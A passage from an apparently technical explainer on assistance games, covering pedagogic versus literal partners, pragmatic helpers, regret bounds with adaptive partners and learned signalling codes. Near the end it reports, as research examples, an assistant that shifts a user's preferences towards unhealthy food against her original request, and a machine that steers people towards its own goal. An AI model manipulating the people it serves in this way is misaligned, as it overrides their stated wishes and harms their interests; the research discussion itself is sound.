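The helpers described so far treat the partner's actions as unintentional evidence. A partner who knows that the helper is learning also has a reason to give evidence on purpose. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who only wants to get across is equally likely to take either route, but a person who wants the robot to learn the rule will walk on the grass.

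A *literal* partner acts as if it were alone, while a *pedagogic* partner chooses its actions partly for what they show the helper. A *literal* helper assumes that its partner is literal, and a *pragmatic* helper assumes that its partner is pedagogic and reads its actions as signals. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal helper lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic helper lowers it to zero, because a pedagogic partner would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal, the grass may be allowed even though the pragmatic helper has ruled that out.

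### Giving up a little reward to be understood

In the paper that introduced assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it can be a mistake for the partner to act optimally in isolation, even when the helper expects the partner to do so. In their example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Only the person knows θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

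Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this choice literally would infer that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, those items are worth 1, but the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 points, and the pair's total rises by about 4. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

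Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. The demonstration that was optimal in isolation went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstration designed to teach also visited the other good area. Across 500 random rewards, the robot had less regret after the teaching demonstrations. The robot also learned best when it expected a moderately noisy person, because if it expected a perfect one, the person could not signal the difference between rewards that predict the same path.

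People do teach like this without being told how. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues had 60 people cross a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. The participants knew which of three colours were safe and which lost points. Some only had to score points. Others were also told that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would share in that person's points. Those being watched scored just as well, but they visited a wider variety of safe colours and revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, against 0.10). A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes a literal demonstrator, recovered the reward more accurately from their paths, so teaching can help even a helper that doesn't expect it.

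### Planning over what the helper believes

The single planner that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to find the best pair of policies doesn't know θ, so it can't simply tell the partner what to do. It has to give the partner a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. If the partner has |A₂| actions and the helper |A₁|, the number of options at each step is

|A₂|^|Θ| × |A₁|

The maze has four pushes and 103,776 placements of the prizes, so the number of possible rules for the partner alone has more than 62,000 digits. The planner must choose among these rules for every belief the helper might hold.

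Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoid this step in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the partner knows θ and can work out what the helper believes, the planner can calculate the partner's best action for each θ directly once it has decided how the helper would respond to each of the partner's actions. This leaves only the helper's |A₁| actions to search. They tested the method on a cooking task in which the helper doesn't know which of several recipes a person wants. With three recipes, the solving time fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four, the older method ran out of memory. The new method also allows for a Boltzmann-rational partner, or any other whose choices depend only on the values of its actions. The general problem is still hard, because planning over beliefs remains PSPACE-complete.

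In one solution, a person who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting makes no progress towards the sandwich, but the helper knows that someone who wanted soup would have taken the tomatoes. Adding an ingredient that both recipes use would have been less clear.

This kind of signalling needs a fairly reliable partner. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) calculates how often a pair would cook the correct recipe out of four.

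| Partner's rationality | Literal partner and helper | Pedagogic partner and pragmatic helper |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These pairs also share a code from the start. Fisac and colleagues point out that more than one code may be good. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red button for a red one, or the reverse, and either works if the helper reads it correctly. They suggest that people usually settle on the more obvious pairing. Still, a particular person may not use the code the planner has chosen. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how two agents can learn a code over many rounds.

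### The most a literal helper can learn

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a literal helper can sometimes learn little from a perfect partner. In its example, a partner and a helper are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, and only the partner knows which. They have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The partner places the third block and the helper places the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

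Let b be the probability that the helper gives the wide shape at the start. A partner who wants the wide shape has only one good move, which is to put its block at the side. One who wants the tall shape has two equally good moves, so a literal helper expects it to use the side half the time. If the partner puts its block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the wide shape = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b/(1 + b)

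At b = 0.2, this is one third. The helper still thinks the tall shape is twice as likely, so it puts the last block on top and finishes the tall shape. If the partner puts its block on top instead, the helper is sure that the partner wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. So the pair builds the tall shape whatever the partner does.

The calculation already assumes a perfectly rational partner, so assuming a more rational one doesn't raise the ceiling. The helper will finish the tall shape whenever b is below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a helper *incorrigible* in the short term, because no move by the partner would correct it. This can also happen with more goals, whenever an action that is optimal for the true goal is also optimal for another.

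### Four levels of reasoning

Their solution is a pragmatic helper that works through three simpler models before it acts:

- H0 is a partner who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal helper, which assumes that its partner is H0 and sometimes makes mistakes.
- H2 is a partner who predicts how R1 would respond to each move and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is the pragmatic helper, which assumes that its partner is H2.

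Suppose b = 0.2 and R1 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. R1 then puts the fourth block at the side with probability 0.34 if the third goes there, and on top with probability 0.12 if the third goes on top. H2 can use these probabilities to calculate the expected points from the last two blocks.

| Third block | H2 wants the wide shape | H2 wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
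| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

H0 was indifferent between the two moves when it wanted the tall shape, but H2 isn't. A block at the side leaves R1 less sure of the goal and so more likely to make a mistake. H2 therefore puts its block on top if it wants the tall shape and at the side if it wants the wide one. If R3 assumes that H2 always picks the better move, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 1. R3 then finishes the wide shape by putting the last block at the side.

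The method relies on R1's imagined mistakes. If R1 never made any, it would build the tall shape whatever H2 did, and H2 would have no reason to prefer one move to the other. If R1 made very few, the difference between the two moves would be so small that only an extremely precise H2 would act on it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below one third, H2's precision must grow exponentially with R1's for the signal to stay clear.

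### When one round is exactly optimal

One round of this reasoning isn't always enough to find the best pair of policies. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that it is enough in *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions:

1. For every goal, H2's best actions are different from its best actions for every other goal.
2. Signalling costs nothing, so after any of these actions the pair can still earn as much as if the helper had known the goal all along.

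No pair can do better than one in which both agents know the goal, so a pair that does equally well is optimal. In such games, the calculation takes a number of steps proportional to |Θ| × |A₁| × |A₂|, far fewer than planning over beliefs requires.

The block game meets both conditions because the pair can earn the full 2 points for either shape, but many games don't. The first condition requires at least as many actions as goals, so four pushes couldn't distinguish all the placements of the prizes in the maze. The paperclip example has infinitely many values of θ and only three signals, and the person with θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 points by using the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open how to extend the method to signals that only narrow down the goal and to codes that take several steps.

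Their simulations calculated what each helper would believe after one move in the block game, for different starting beliefs and degrees of partner rationality. As the partner became more rational, the literal helper's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic helper's rose towards certainty. These results confirm the algebra, but no people took part. The analysis also excludes clearly bad moves, such as placing a block far from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such moves are very unlikely under either goal, and that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. An unskilled partner may make such moves often, and a helper that stops each time won't be much use.

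### What if the partner isn't teaching?

A pragmatic helper will misread a partner who acts as if alone. In the block game with b = 0.2, a literal partner who wants the tall shape puts its block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic helper then builds the wide one. If the starting belief is accurate and the partner makes no slips, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | Literal partner | Pedagogic partner |
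|---|---|---|
| Literal helper | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic helper | 60% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations of partner and helper rank in the same order in any game with a common reward, though some may tie. A pedagogic partner with a pragmatic helper does best, followed by a pedagogic partner with a literal helper, a literal partner with a literal helper, and finally a literal partner with a pragmatic helper. The proof compares neighbours in the ranking. The top two are in this order because the pragmatic helper is the best reply to a pedagogic partner, and the bottom two because the literal helper is the best reply to a literal one. The middle two follow from the definition of a pedagogic partner, who must do at least as well with a literal helper as a literal partner does. So mistaking a literal partner for a teacher is never better than the opposite mistake. Which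 helper to build still depends on how many partners teach. In the block game at b = 0.2, the pragmatic helper does better on average if more than half of them teach.

To test this with real people, Milli and Dragan used the paths that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured tiles. A literal and a pragmatic helper each had to work out which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic helper did worse with people who were only scoring than the literal helper did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the pragmatic helper also did slightly worse than the literal helper with people who were teaching, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic helper was clearly better when a program generated the paths from the model of a teacher, so the real teachers must have differed from that model in a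 way that affected the result.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the model predicted. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic helper's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal helper's hardly changed. But the pragmatic helper was still more accurate, so the mixture can't explain the whole result. A mixed model predicted people's actions much better, but giving it to the pragmatic helper didn't improve the helper's performance on the real data.

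To show why better prediction may not lead to better inference, Milli and Dragan construct a small dataset in which one model predicts people's actions better than another but is worse at identifying their goals. The better predictor matches the frequency of every action exactly, but its goal inferences are worse because the helper wrongly assumes that the two goals are equally common. The example proves that better prediction can come with worse inference, but it doesn't show that this is what went wrong with the coloured tiles.

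Malik and colleagues got more favourable results for a pragmatic helper in a pilot study of 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person cooked with a pragmatic helper and a literal one, and knew which was which. The helpers did about equally well with two to four possible recipes, but the pragmatic one did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they had behaved in much the same way with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. The task lasted only two steps, which may have made teaching unusually easy.

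Their simulations suggest that the partner's behaviour can matter more than the helper's assumptions. They paired four partners with four helpers, two pragmatic and two literal. On average, a pedagogic partner succeeded 94 per cent of the time if it made no slips and 91 per cent if it was Boltzmann-rational. A literal partner succeeded 70 per cent of the time if it made no slips and 41 per cent if it was Boltzmann-rational. Each helper's average success rate was between 66 and 77 per cent.

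### The case for responding to correction

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan with a different argument: a pragmatic helper responds more to what the partner does, whether or not its model of the partner is accurate, and this gives the partner more control over the outcome. They say it also avoids some of the overconfidence of literal helpers. They did not test these claims on people or on partners who don't fit the model.

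The block game supports part of the argument. Suppose a literal partner wants the wide shape and b is 0.2. It puts its block at the side because that is its only good move. The pragmatic helper then builds the right shape every time, although the partner wasn't trying to teach, while the literal helper builds the wrong one every time. When a literal partner wants the tall shape, the pragmatic helper is right only half the time, while the literal helper is always right. But that partner can avoid the error by putting its block on top, whereas a partner who wants the wide shape has no way to correct the literal helper.

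So the choice depends on how much the designer trusts the starting belief. If one partner in five does want the wide shape, the literal helper is right more often unless enough partners teach. If the starting probability of 0.2 is wrong, a helper that no move can correct is much worse. Milli and Dragan's experiment doesn't refute the reply, because they measure how often the helper infers the right reward, and the reply is about whether a partner can change a wrong inference.

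A helper could also remain unsure how much the partner means to convey through its actions. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, study this in language, with an expert who guides someone picking mushrooms. The expert may point to one mushroom or explain which features make mushrooms good or bad. Pointing is better if the expert is thinking only about the next choice, and explaining is better if the learner will choose alone for a long time. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) shows that a pragmatic listener can do worse than a literal one if it overestimates how far ahead the speaker is planning, because it reads too much into the advice. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon along with the reward drew more cautious conclusions and avoided that risk. Sumers and colleagues also found that such a listener could recover the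 rewards from what real people chose to say. With the coloured tiles, by contrast, allowing for a mixture of teaching and acting didn't help.

A helper needs to change what it does when it notices that a partner's signals are unreliable. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave three language models building instructions from two speakers. One speaker left out a block's colour or the number of blocks only when the context made the missing detail clear, while the other sometimes left these out when the obvious guess was wrong. The models became less confident with the second speaker, but they didn't use this to decide when a clarifying question was worth asking. Some asked both speakers too many questions, and others guessed.

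### Partners who can't teach well

A partner that is good at the task can still be bad at teaching it. Suppose the partner in the block game is Boltzmann-rational with β = 3. If it were building the wide shape alone, it would misplace a block only about once in 400 tries, because a misplaced block scores 2 points less than a correct one. But if it wants the tall shape and chooses as H2 does, the better signal is worth only 0.44 points more than the worse one, so it sends the worse one 21 per cent of the time. A pragmatic helper that allows for this raises its belief in the wide shape only to 0.53 after a block at the side. The pair builds the right shape 82 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent with a literal helper. With β = 1, the belief reaches only 0.31, so the pragmatic helper finishes the tall shape, just as the literal one does.

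Milli and Dragan's theorem allows for more mistakes. The partner can be irrational in any way, provided that its attempts to teach don't reduce what it achieves with a literal helper. A very poor teacher might still break this condition, for example by taking a confusing detour to emphasise something the helper already knew. The ranking wouldn't then guarantee that a literal helper with this teacher does any better than a pragmatic helper with a literal partner. None of the experiments with people tested teachers this poor. The crowdworkers in the coloured-tile experiment knew which colours were safe and had no trouble scoring, and most participants in the cooking study had technical training.

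A demonstration can complete a task and still teach it poorly. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, trained robots to imitate demonstrations without inferring a reward. In simulation, every demonstration completed its task, but the robots succeeded 70 percentage points less often on average when the path, the angle of contact or the timing varied from one demonstration to the next. The researchers then asked 20 people with no knowledge of robotics to demonstrate how to pick up blocks. Half practised with a headset that showed where to move, how to grip and how fast to go, and the other half practised just as much without these cues.

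Afterwards, both groups gave new demonstrations without guidance, and the researchers checked that every demonstration succeeded. Robots that learned from the guided group still did 63 percentage points better on average at handling blocks. Two months later, without further practice, the guided group's robots were 39 points better with unfamiliar fruit. An earlier experiment, *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), found that guidance improved a robot's learning by 89 per cent on the skill people had practised teaching and by 70 per cent on skills they hadn't.

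These results show that ordinary practice and a wish to help may not make someone a good teacher, but training can. They don't show whether a helper should be literal or pragmatic, because imitation is a different problem from inferring a reward. Milli and Dragan had already suggested making robots easier to teach instead of making them read more into what people do. In the 2026 study, that meant first finding out which demonstrations the robot could learn from. Experts then had to turn those findings into cues that a beginner could follow.

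## Learning together when both agents change

Suppose the helper unlocks either the east or the west door each day, the partner pushes east or west, and each copies what the other did the day before. If the helper starts on the west and the partner on the east, they swap sides every day and never match. Each knows exactly what the other did yesterday, but the other has switched sides since then.

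The helpers described so far mostly avoid this problem because their partner follows a fixed rule that includes its mistakes. Research on real assistants often avoids it too. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, found that 23 used one-off designs in which neither side adapts, and that only one side adapts in most of the rest.

### A partner who changes slowly

Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, ask what a helper can guarantee without any model of how its partner changes. Their helper knows the reward and the transition probabilities. In each of T episodes, both agents choose a policy without knowing the other's, and afterwards each sees the other's whole policy. The partner may behave badly and may change for any reason, including in response to the helper. The only restriction is on how much its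 policy can change between consecutive episodes:

ρ = max over s and t of Σ | π₂ᵗ(b | s) − π₂ᵗ⁻¹(b | s) |

The superscripts mark the episode, and the sum runs over the partner's actions b. If the partner pushes east 60 per cent of the time one day and 59 per cent the next, and west the rest of the time, the sum is 0.02.

The helper's regret is

R(T) = max over π₁ of Σ [ ηᵗ(π₁) − ηᵗ(π₁ᵗ) ]

where ηᵗ(π₁) is the long-run average reward per step that π₁ would earn with the partner's policy from episode t. The benchmark is the best single policy the helper could have used throughout, assuming that the partner would have behaved in the same way.

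After each episode, the helper calculates the value of each of its actions in each state, given the partner's latest policy, and shifts probability towards the better actions. It counts the latest episode twice, since the partner will probably behave much the same next time, and ignores anything more than Γ episodes old. The simplest way to forget old episodes is to restart every Γ episodes, but Radanovic and colleagues worry that a person may react badly when the helper suddenly changes. Their main algorithm instead calculates a policy for every window from 1 to Γ episodes and plays the average, which changes gradually.

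A long window gives the helper more evidence, but more of it is out of date. Apart from constants, the bound on regret is T × Γ^(−3/4) + ρ × T × Γ. If ρ shrinks in proportion to T^(−α), the best window is about T^(4α/7) episodes, and regret grows as T^(1−3α/7), or as T^(1/4) if that is larger. With 10,000 episodes and constants ignored, this gives:

| Largest change per episode (ρ) | Window in episodes | Regret per episode |
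|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 193 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.37 |

Even the slowest of these partners could shift halfway from always pushing east to always pushing west by the end. But if ρ doesn't shrink as T grows, learning is probably intractable. Radanovic and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm whose regret grew more slowly than T would solve agnostic parity learning, a noisy pattern-finding problem widely believed to have no efficient solution.

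Low regret doesn't guarantee a good joint result, because the partner may act so badly that the pair earns little whatever the helper does. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition called *smoothness*, which limits how much damage the partner can do when the helper plays its policy from an optimal pair. For example, if that policy earns at least 80 per cent of the optimal reward with any partner, and the helper's average regret goes to zero, the pair will earn at least 80 per cent of the optimum in the long run.

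### A forgiving partner can still defeat every learner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a more demanding benchmark. Their agents play the same one-step game over and over, and the helper knows the payoffs. The partner's strategy φ can depend on everything that has happened so far. If V is the long-run average payoff, then the *adaptive regret* of a helper with strategy π is

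max over e of V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

where e is one of a set of alternatives, such as always opening the same door. The difference from ordinary regret is that V(e, φ) includes how the partner would have reacted if the helper had used e from the start.

No helper can always do well by this measure if a single wrong move can permanently end its partner's cooperation. Suppose that matching on either side is worth 2 points and the partner has a safe action worth 1. One partner pushes east until the helper opens the west door, then plays safe forever. Another does the same with the directions reversed. Whichever door the helper opens first, it permanently loses the cooperation of one of these partners. If it tosses a coin to choose, it averages 1.5 points with either partner instead of 2.

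Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only *open-ended* partners. With such a partner, if the helper repeats one action forever, its average payoff eventually reaches the same level whatever it did before. For example, a partner might respond to the helper's most frequent past action. If the helper has opened west for 100 days, it has to open east 101 times before this partner follows. The partner always switches eventually, but it takes longer if the helper has opened west for longer.

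Even with forgiving partners, no learning algorithm is safe. In a game with N doors, where a match is worth 1 point, Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every algorithm there is a forgiving partner who leaves it with an adaptive regret of at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ can be as small as you like. With ten doors, that is about 0.32 points per round.

The proof uses a different partner depending on whether the helper ever stops exploring. If the helper eventually settles on a door, the partner pushes at random until the helper has probably settled. From then on, the partner is willing to match one door, the one the helper was least likely to choose. The helper will usually earn 0.1 points per round at its chosen door, although the other door would have earned 1. If the helper never settles, the partner predicts how long the helper will stay at each door and waits a little longer before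 starting to match. The helper sees only random pushes and again earns about 0.1, although it would have earned 1 by staying at any door. Combining these two partners gives the bound for algorithms that sometimes settle and sometimes don't.

The two papers differ in whether they limit how fast the partner changes. Radanovic and colleagues need such a limit for their regret bound, while Loftin and Oliehoek's partner can switch at once and wait as long as it likes. The limit alone wouldn't help the restless helper, because its partner pushes at random in nearly every round and so hardly changes. Every door earns 0.1 against random pushes, so the helper has no regret by Radanovic and colleagues' measure, which doesn't account for what the partner would have done if the helper had stayed. Their guarantee about joint reward doesn't apply either, because it requires a smooth game. The doors game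 isn't smooth, since the helper's half of the best plan earns nothing if the partner pushes somewhere else.

A partner who outwaits the helper in this way has to know the helper's algorithm, and seems unlikely outside a proof. In some cases its strategy is not even computable, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable helper could succeed with every computable forgiving partner. They suggest assuming that the partner adapts rationally, for example that it uses a complicated adaptive strategy only when it expects to gain. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) take a more practical approach and train the helper with partners that adapt. In the cooking game Overcooked, their method did better than earlier ones with new adaptive partners and with real people.

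Limits on the partner's memory also help. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies opponents who may have a different reward and who see the learner's policy before replying. Its benchmark, *policy regret*, also counts how the opponent would have reacted. If the opponent remembers everything, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. If it remembers only the last few policies and responds to them by a fixed rule, the learner can learn its response to any policy by repeating that policy a few times. But the helper in the cart maze has 6³⁹², or about 10³⁰⁵, deterministic policies to try. Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this search by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and the regret then grows only as √T. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate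 to learners who can't see the whole state and to opponents whose memories fade geometrically. The partner who replies to the helper's most frequent action doesn't qualify, because it weights every day equally.

### Learning a shared code

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design both agents' learning algorithms, so neither has to cope with an arbitrary partner. In each of T rounds, the partner sees a preference θ and acts. The helper sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference may change every round, but it doesn't depend on what the agents do.

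The partner's policy π₂ gives an action for each preference, and the helper's policy π₁ gives a response to each of the partner's actions. The pair's *assistance regret* is

α × max over π₁ and π₂ of Σ r(π₁, π₂; θᵗ) − Σ r(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ; θᵗ)

With α = 1, assistance regret compares the pair's reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. With a smaller α, the benchmark is only a fraction of that reward. Unlike the helper's regret in the cart maze, assistance regret also counts reward lost through the partner's mistakes.

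Trying every pair of policies to find the best one is impractical even in small games. With 10 preferences and 10 actions for each agent, the partner and the helper each have 10¹⁰ possible policies, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

Half of this search is unnecessary, because once the helper's policy is known, the partner's best action for each preference is easy to find. The rest has a useful structure, as a small example shows. A partner wants one of six drinks, each equally likely, and can press a red or a blue button. The helper can bring one of three trays, and the pair earns 1 point if the tray holds the drink the partner wants.

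| Tray | Drinks |
|---|---|
| A | Tea, coffee, milk |
| B | Coffee, milk, juice, water |
| C | Juice, water, lemonade |

The helper's policy assigns a tray to each button. If the red button brings tray A and the blue button does nothing yet, the pair earns 3/6 on average. If one button already brings tray B, using the other for tray A adds only 1/6, because B also has coffee and milk. Adding a response never lowers the average reward, but it adds less when the helper already has other responses. A function with these diminishing returns is *submodular*, and efficient methods can nearly maximize such functions.

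Taking the biggest gain at each step would choose B and then A or C, for 5/6, although A and C together cover every drink. The algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead gives each possible response a probability and improves these probabilities after every round. Then it picks one response for each button at random. This random choice can lose reward. If each of k buttons has a 1/k chance of bringing the right tray, the probabilities sum to 1, and the algorithm scores them as though the pair were certain to get it. The real chance that at least one button works is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is 0.75 for two buttons and 0.65 for ten, and approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, as k grows.

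So their guarantee uses α = 1 − 1/e. If the best pair of policies earns 0.9 points per round, the learners are guaranteed to approach only 0.57, although they may do better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes.) They prove this by turning *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing k sets to cover as many items as possible, into a game like the one with the trays. The result concerns the worst case, and some games are easier, such as the drinks example, which a person could solve by looking at it.

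### Why the partner should change rarely

The agents also have to arrive at the same joint plan separately. In the algorithm of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the partner calculates a plan for both agents from the preferences it has seen and plays its own half. The helper doesn't know the plan and learns by trial and error how to respond to each of the partner's actions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that

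assistance regret ≤ planner's regret + helper's tracking regret + δT

The *planner's regret* is what the pair would lose even if the helper followed the partner's plan perfectly. *Tracking regret* compares the helper with a sequence of policies that changes only a limited number of times, here once for each change in the plan. The last term allows for a small probability δ that the plan changes more often than expected.

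The proof adds and subtracts the reward the pair would have earned if both had followed the plan. This splits the total loss into the plan's shortfall from the benchmark and the helper's shortfall from the plan. While the plan stays the same, the helper has a fixed target to learn.

The number of changes matters because the tracking regret of standard methods grows as √(T × p), where T is the number of rounds and p is the number of stretches between changes. Ignoring constants, the regret over 10,000 rounds is 100 if the plan never changes, 1,000 if it has 100 stretches, and 10,000 if it changes every round. The last figure is no guarantee, since it equals the number of rounds. The informed partner should therefore change its plan rarely, and the helper should adapt quickly when it does. These changes can be large, whereas the partner studied by Radanovic and colleagues could change in every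 episode but only slightly.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a planner that changes its policy about √T times, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the numbers of actions. The planner reuses the same random numbers whenever it turns probabilities into a definite policy, so the policy changes only when the probabilities do. Substituting √T for the number of changes p in √(T × p) gives assistance regret that grows as T^(3/4).

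A code agreed in advance reduces this to √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Whenever the plan changes, the partner signals it by playing a random string of actions that both agents already know, then uses its next actions to spell out the helper's new policy, so the helper doesn't need to relearn it. With 10 actions each and 10,000 rounds, the signal takes 8 actions and the policy takes 10, and the chance that the signal ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. Whether agents can reach the √T rate without such a code is an open question.

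Halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate and four times as many at the √T rate. Both bounds also grow with the numbers of actions. If each agent has 10 actions and the unstated constants are 1, the T^(3/4) bound improves on the trivial limit only after 100 trillion rounds, and the √T bound only after several billion. The algorithms may learn much sooner, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

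*CooT* (2025) measured how quickly a simulated cook in Overcooked adapted when its partner was suddenly replaced by one with different habits. The cook needed 3.67 episodes on average to do as well as it would have without the switch. That is quick enough for occasional changes of partner, but each partner kept the same habits between switches.

Experiments with people also suggest that a fast-adapting machine lets the person lead. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), 20 people tried to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible by moving a mouse or finger. The bar's height also depended on a hidden action by the machine, which had a different goal. When the machine adapted slowly, play settled where neither side could gain by changing its action alone. When the machine adapted fast, play moved to the outcome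 the person would choose as leader, which was better for the person.

In another experiment, the machine varied its rule for responding to people and kept the changes that served its own goal. Although people still responded well to what they saw, play moved to the machine's best outcome, which left people worse off. If both sides shared a reward, this process would help both. But a helper that is wrong about the reward could steer its partner towards the wrong goal in the same way.

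### When the premises fail

Unlike the helper in the cart maze, the helper in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' setting sees the reward after every round. It doesn't know what the partner wanted, but it knows how well its response worked. Reliable ratings might give an assistant similar information. Radanovic and colleagues, like Loftin and Oliehoek, make the stronger assumption that the helper knows the reward from the start.

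*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) shows how cooperation can fail when only the partner sees the reward and is still learning what it likes. In each round, the partner suggests an option, the helper decides which one to take, and the partner sees how good it was. If the partner already knows the best option but sometimes suggests another by mistake, the helper can take whatever the partner has suggested most often, and its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds they play. If the partner is still learning, the same rule can leave them both stuck with a worse option. For example, if the options are restaurants, one bad meal at a good restaurant may stop the partner suggesting it, and then neither tries it again.

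The helper can avoid the trap by occasionally trying every option itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss then goes to zero if the partner's most frequent suggestion is the option that has looked best so far. They also find that a poor learner can be easy to help. A partner that repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never stops making mistakes when it acts alone, but the helper can tell from its next suggestion whether the last option succeeded. A helper that knows this rule can do as well as the best possible learner that sees the rewards directly.

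The guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also requires a partner who runs their planning algorithm, which no person would do unaided. Random slips do limited damage if they don't depend on what the helper is doing. Each adds at most 1 point of regret beyond the bound, so a partner who slips in a tenth of the rounds adds up to 0.1 to the average regret. More practice by the helper won't remove this loss. A partner who keeps changing its mind is worse, because the helper may never catch up.

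The last premise is that preferences don't react to how the agents play. Suppose the partner has nine buttons to signal which of ten items it wants, and the pair earns 1 point if the helper brings the right one. An opponent who knows both agents' algorithms and everything they have done chooses what the partner wants next. Each button can bring at most one item with probability above one half, so at least one item has no such button. The opponent can always choose that item, so the pair earns at most 0.5 points per round on average. In hindsight, a fixed code that left out the least-wanted item would have earned at least 0.9 per round. The pair therefore loses at least 0.4 points per round compared with that code, however long it learns. Even compared with 63 per cent of that code's score, it loses about 0.07 per round.

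People's preferences can change because of what a helper does, though not in order to defeat it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, instead influences her until she enjoys unhealthy food without guilt, and she eventually approves of what it did. Assistance regret would be measured against what Alice wanted at the time of each meal, so the assistant would have little regret if it brought her unhealthy food when she wanted it, even though she had originally asked it to refuse.

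## Planning with a learned model of real people

Most of the helpers described so far were designed for partners whose mistakes follow a formula, but nobody has such a formula for real people. One alternative is to record people doing a task, train a program to act like them (a *human model*), and let the helper practise with it. If the model behaves unlike people, the helper may learn habits that are useless or harmful with a real partner.

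Laidlaw and colleagues were the first to test this approach in a large assistance game. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while theirs has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A helper in the cart maze could in principle store a probability for each of the 103,776 placements of the prizes, but no computer could store 10⁴⁰⁰ probabilities.

### A house that only the partner can see

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Its world is a grid of 11×10×10 cells, and each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The partner sees the blueprint of a house as a transparent overlay. The helper sees the world and everything the partner does, but not the blueprint. At each step, each can move one cell, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, but only a few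 are within reach at any moment.

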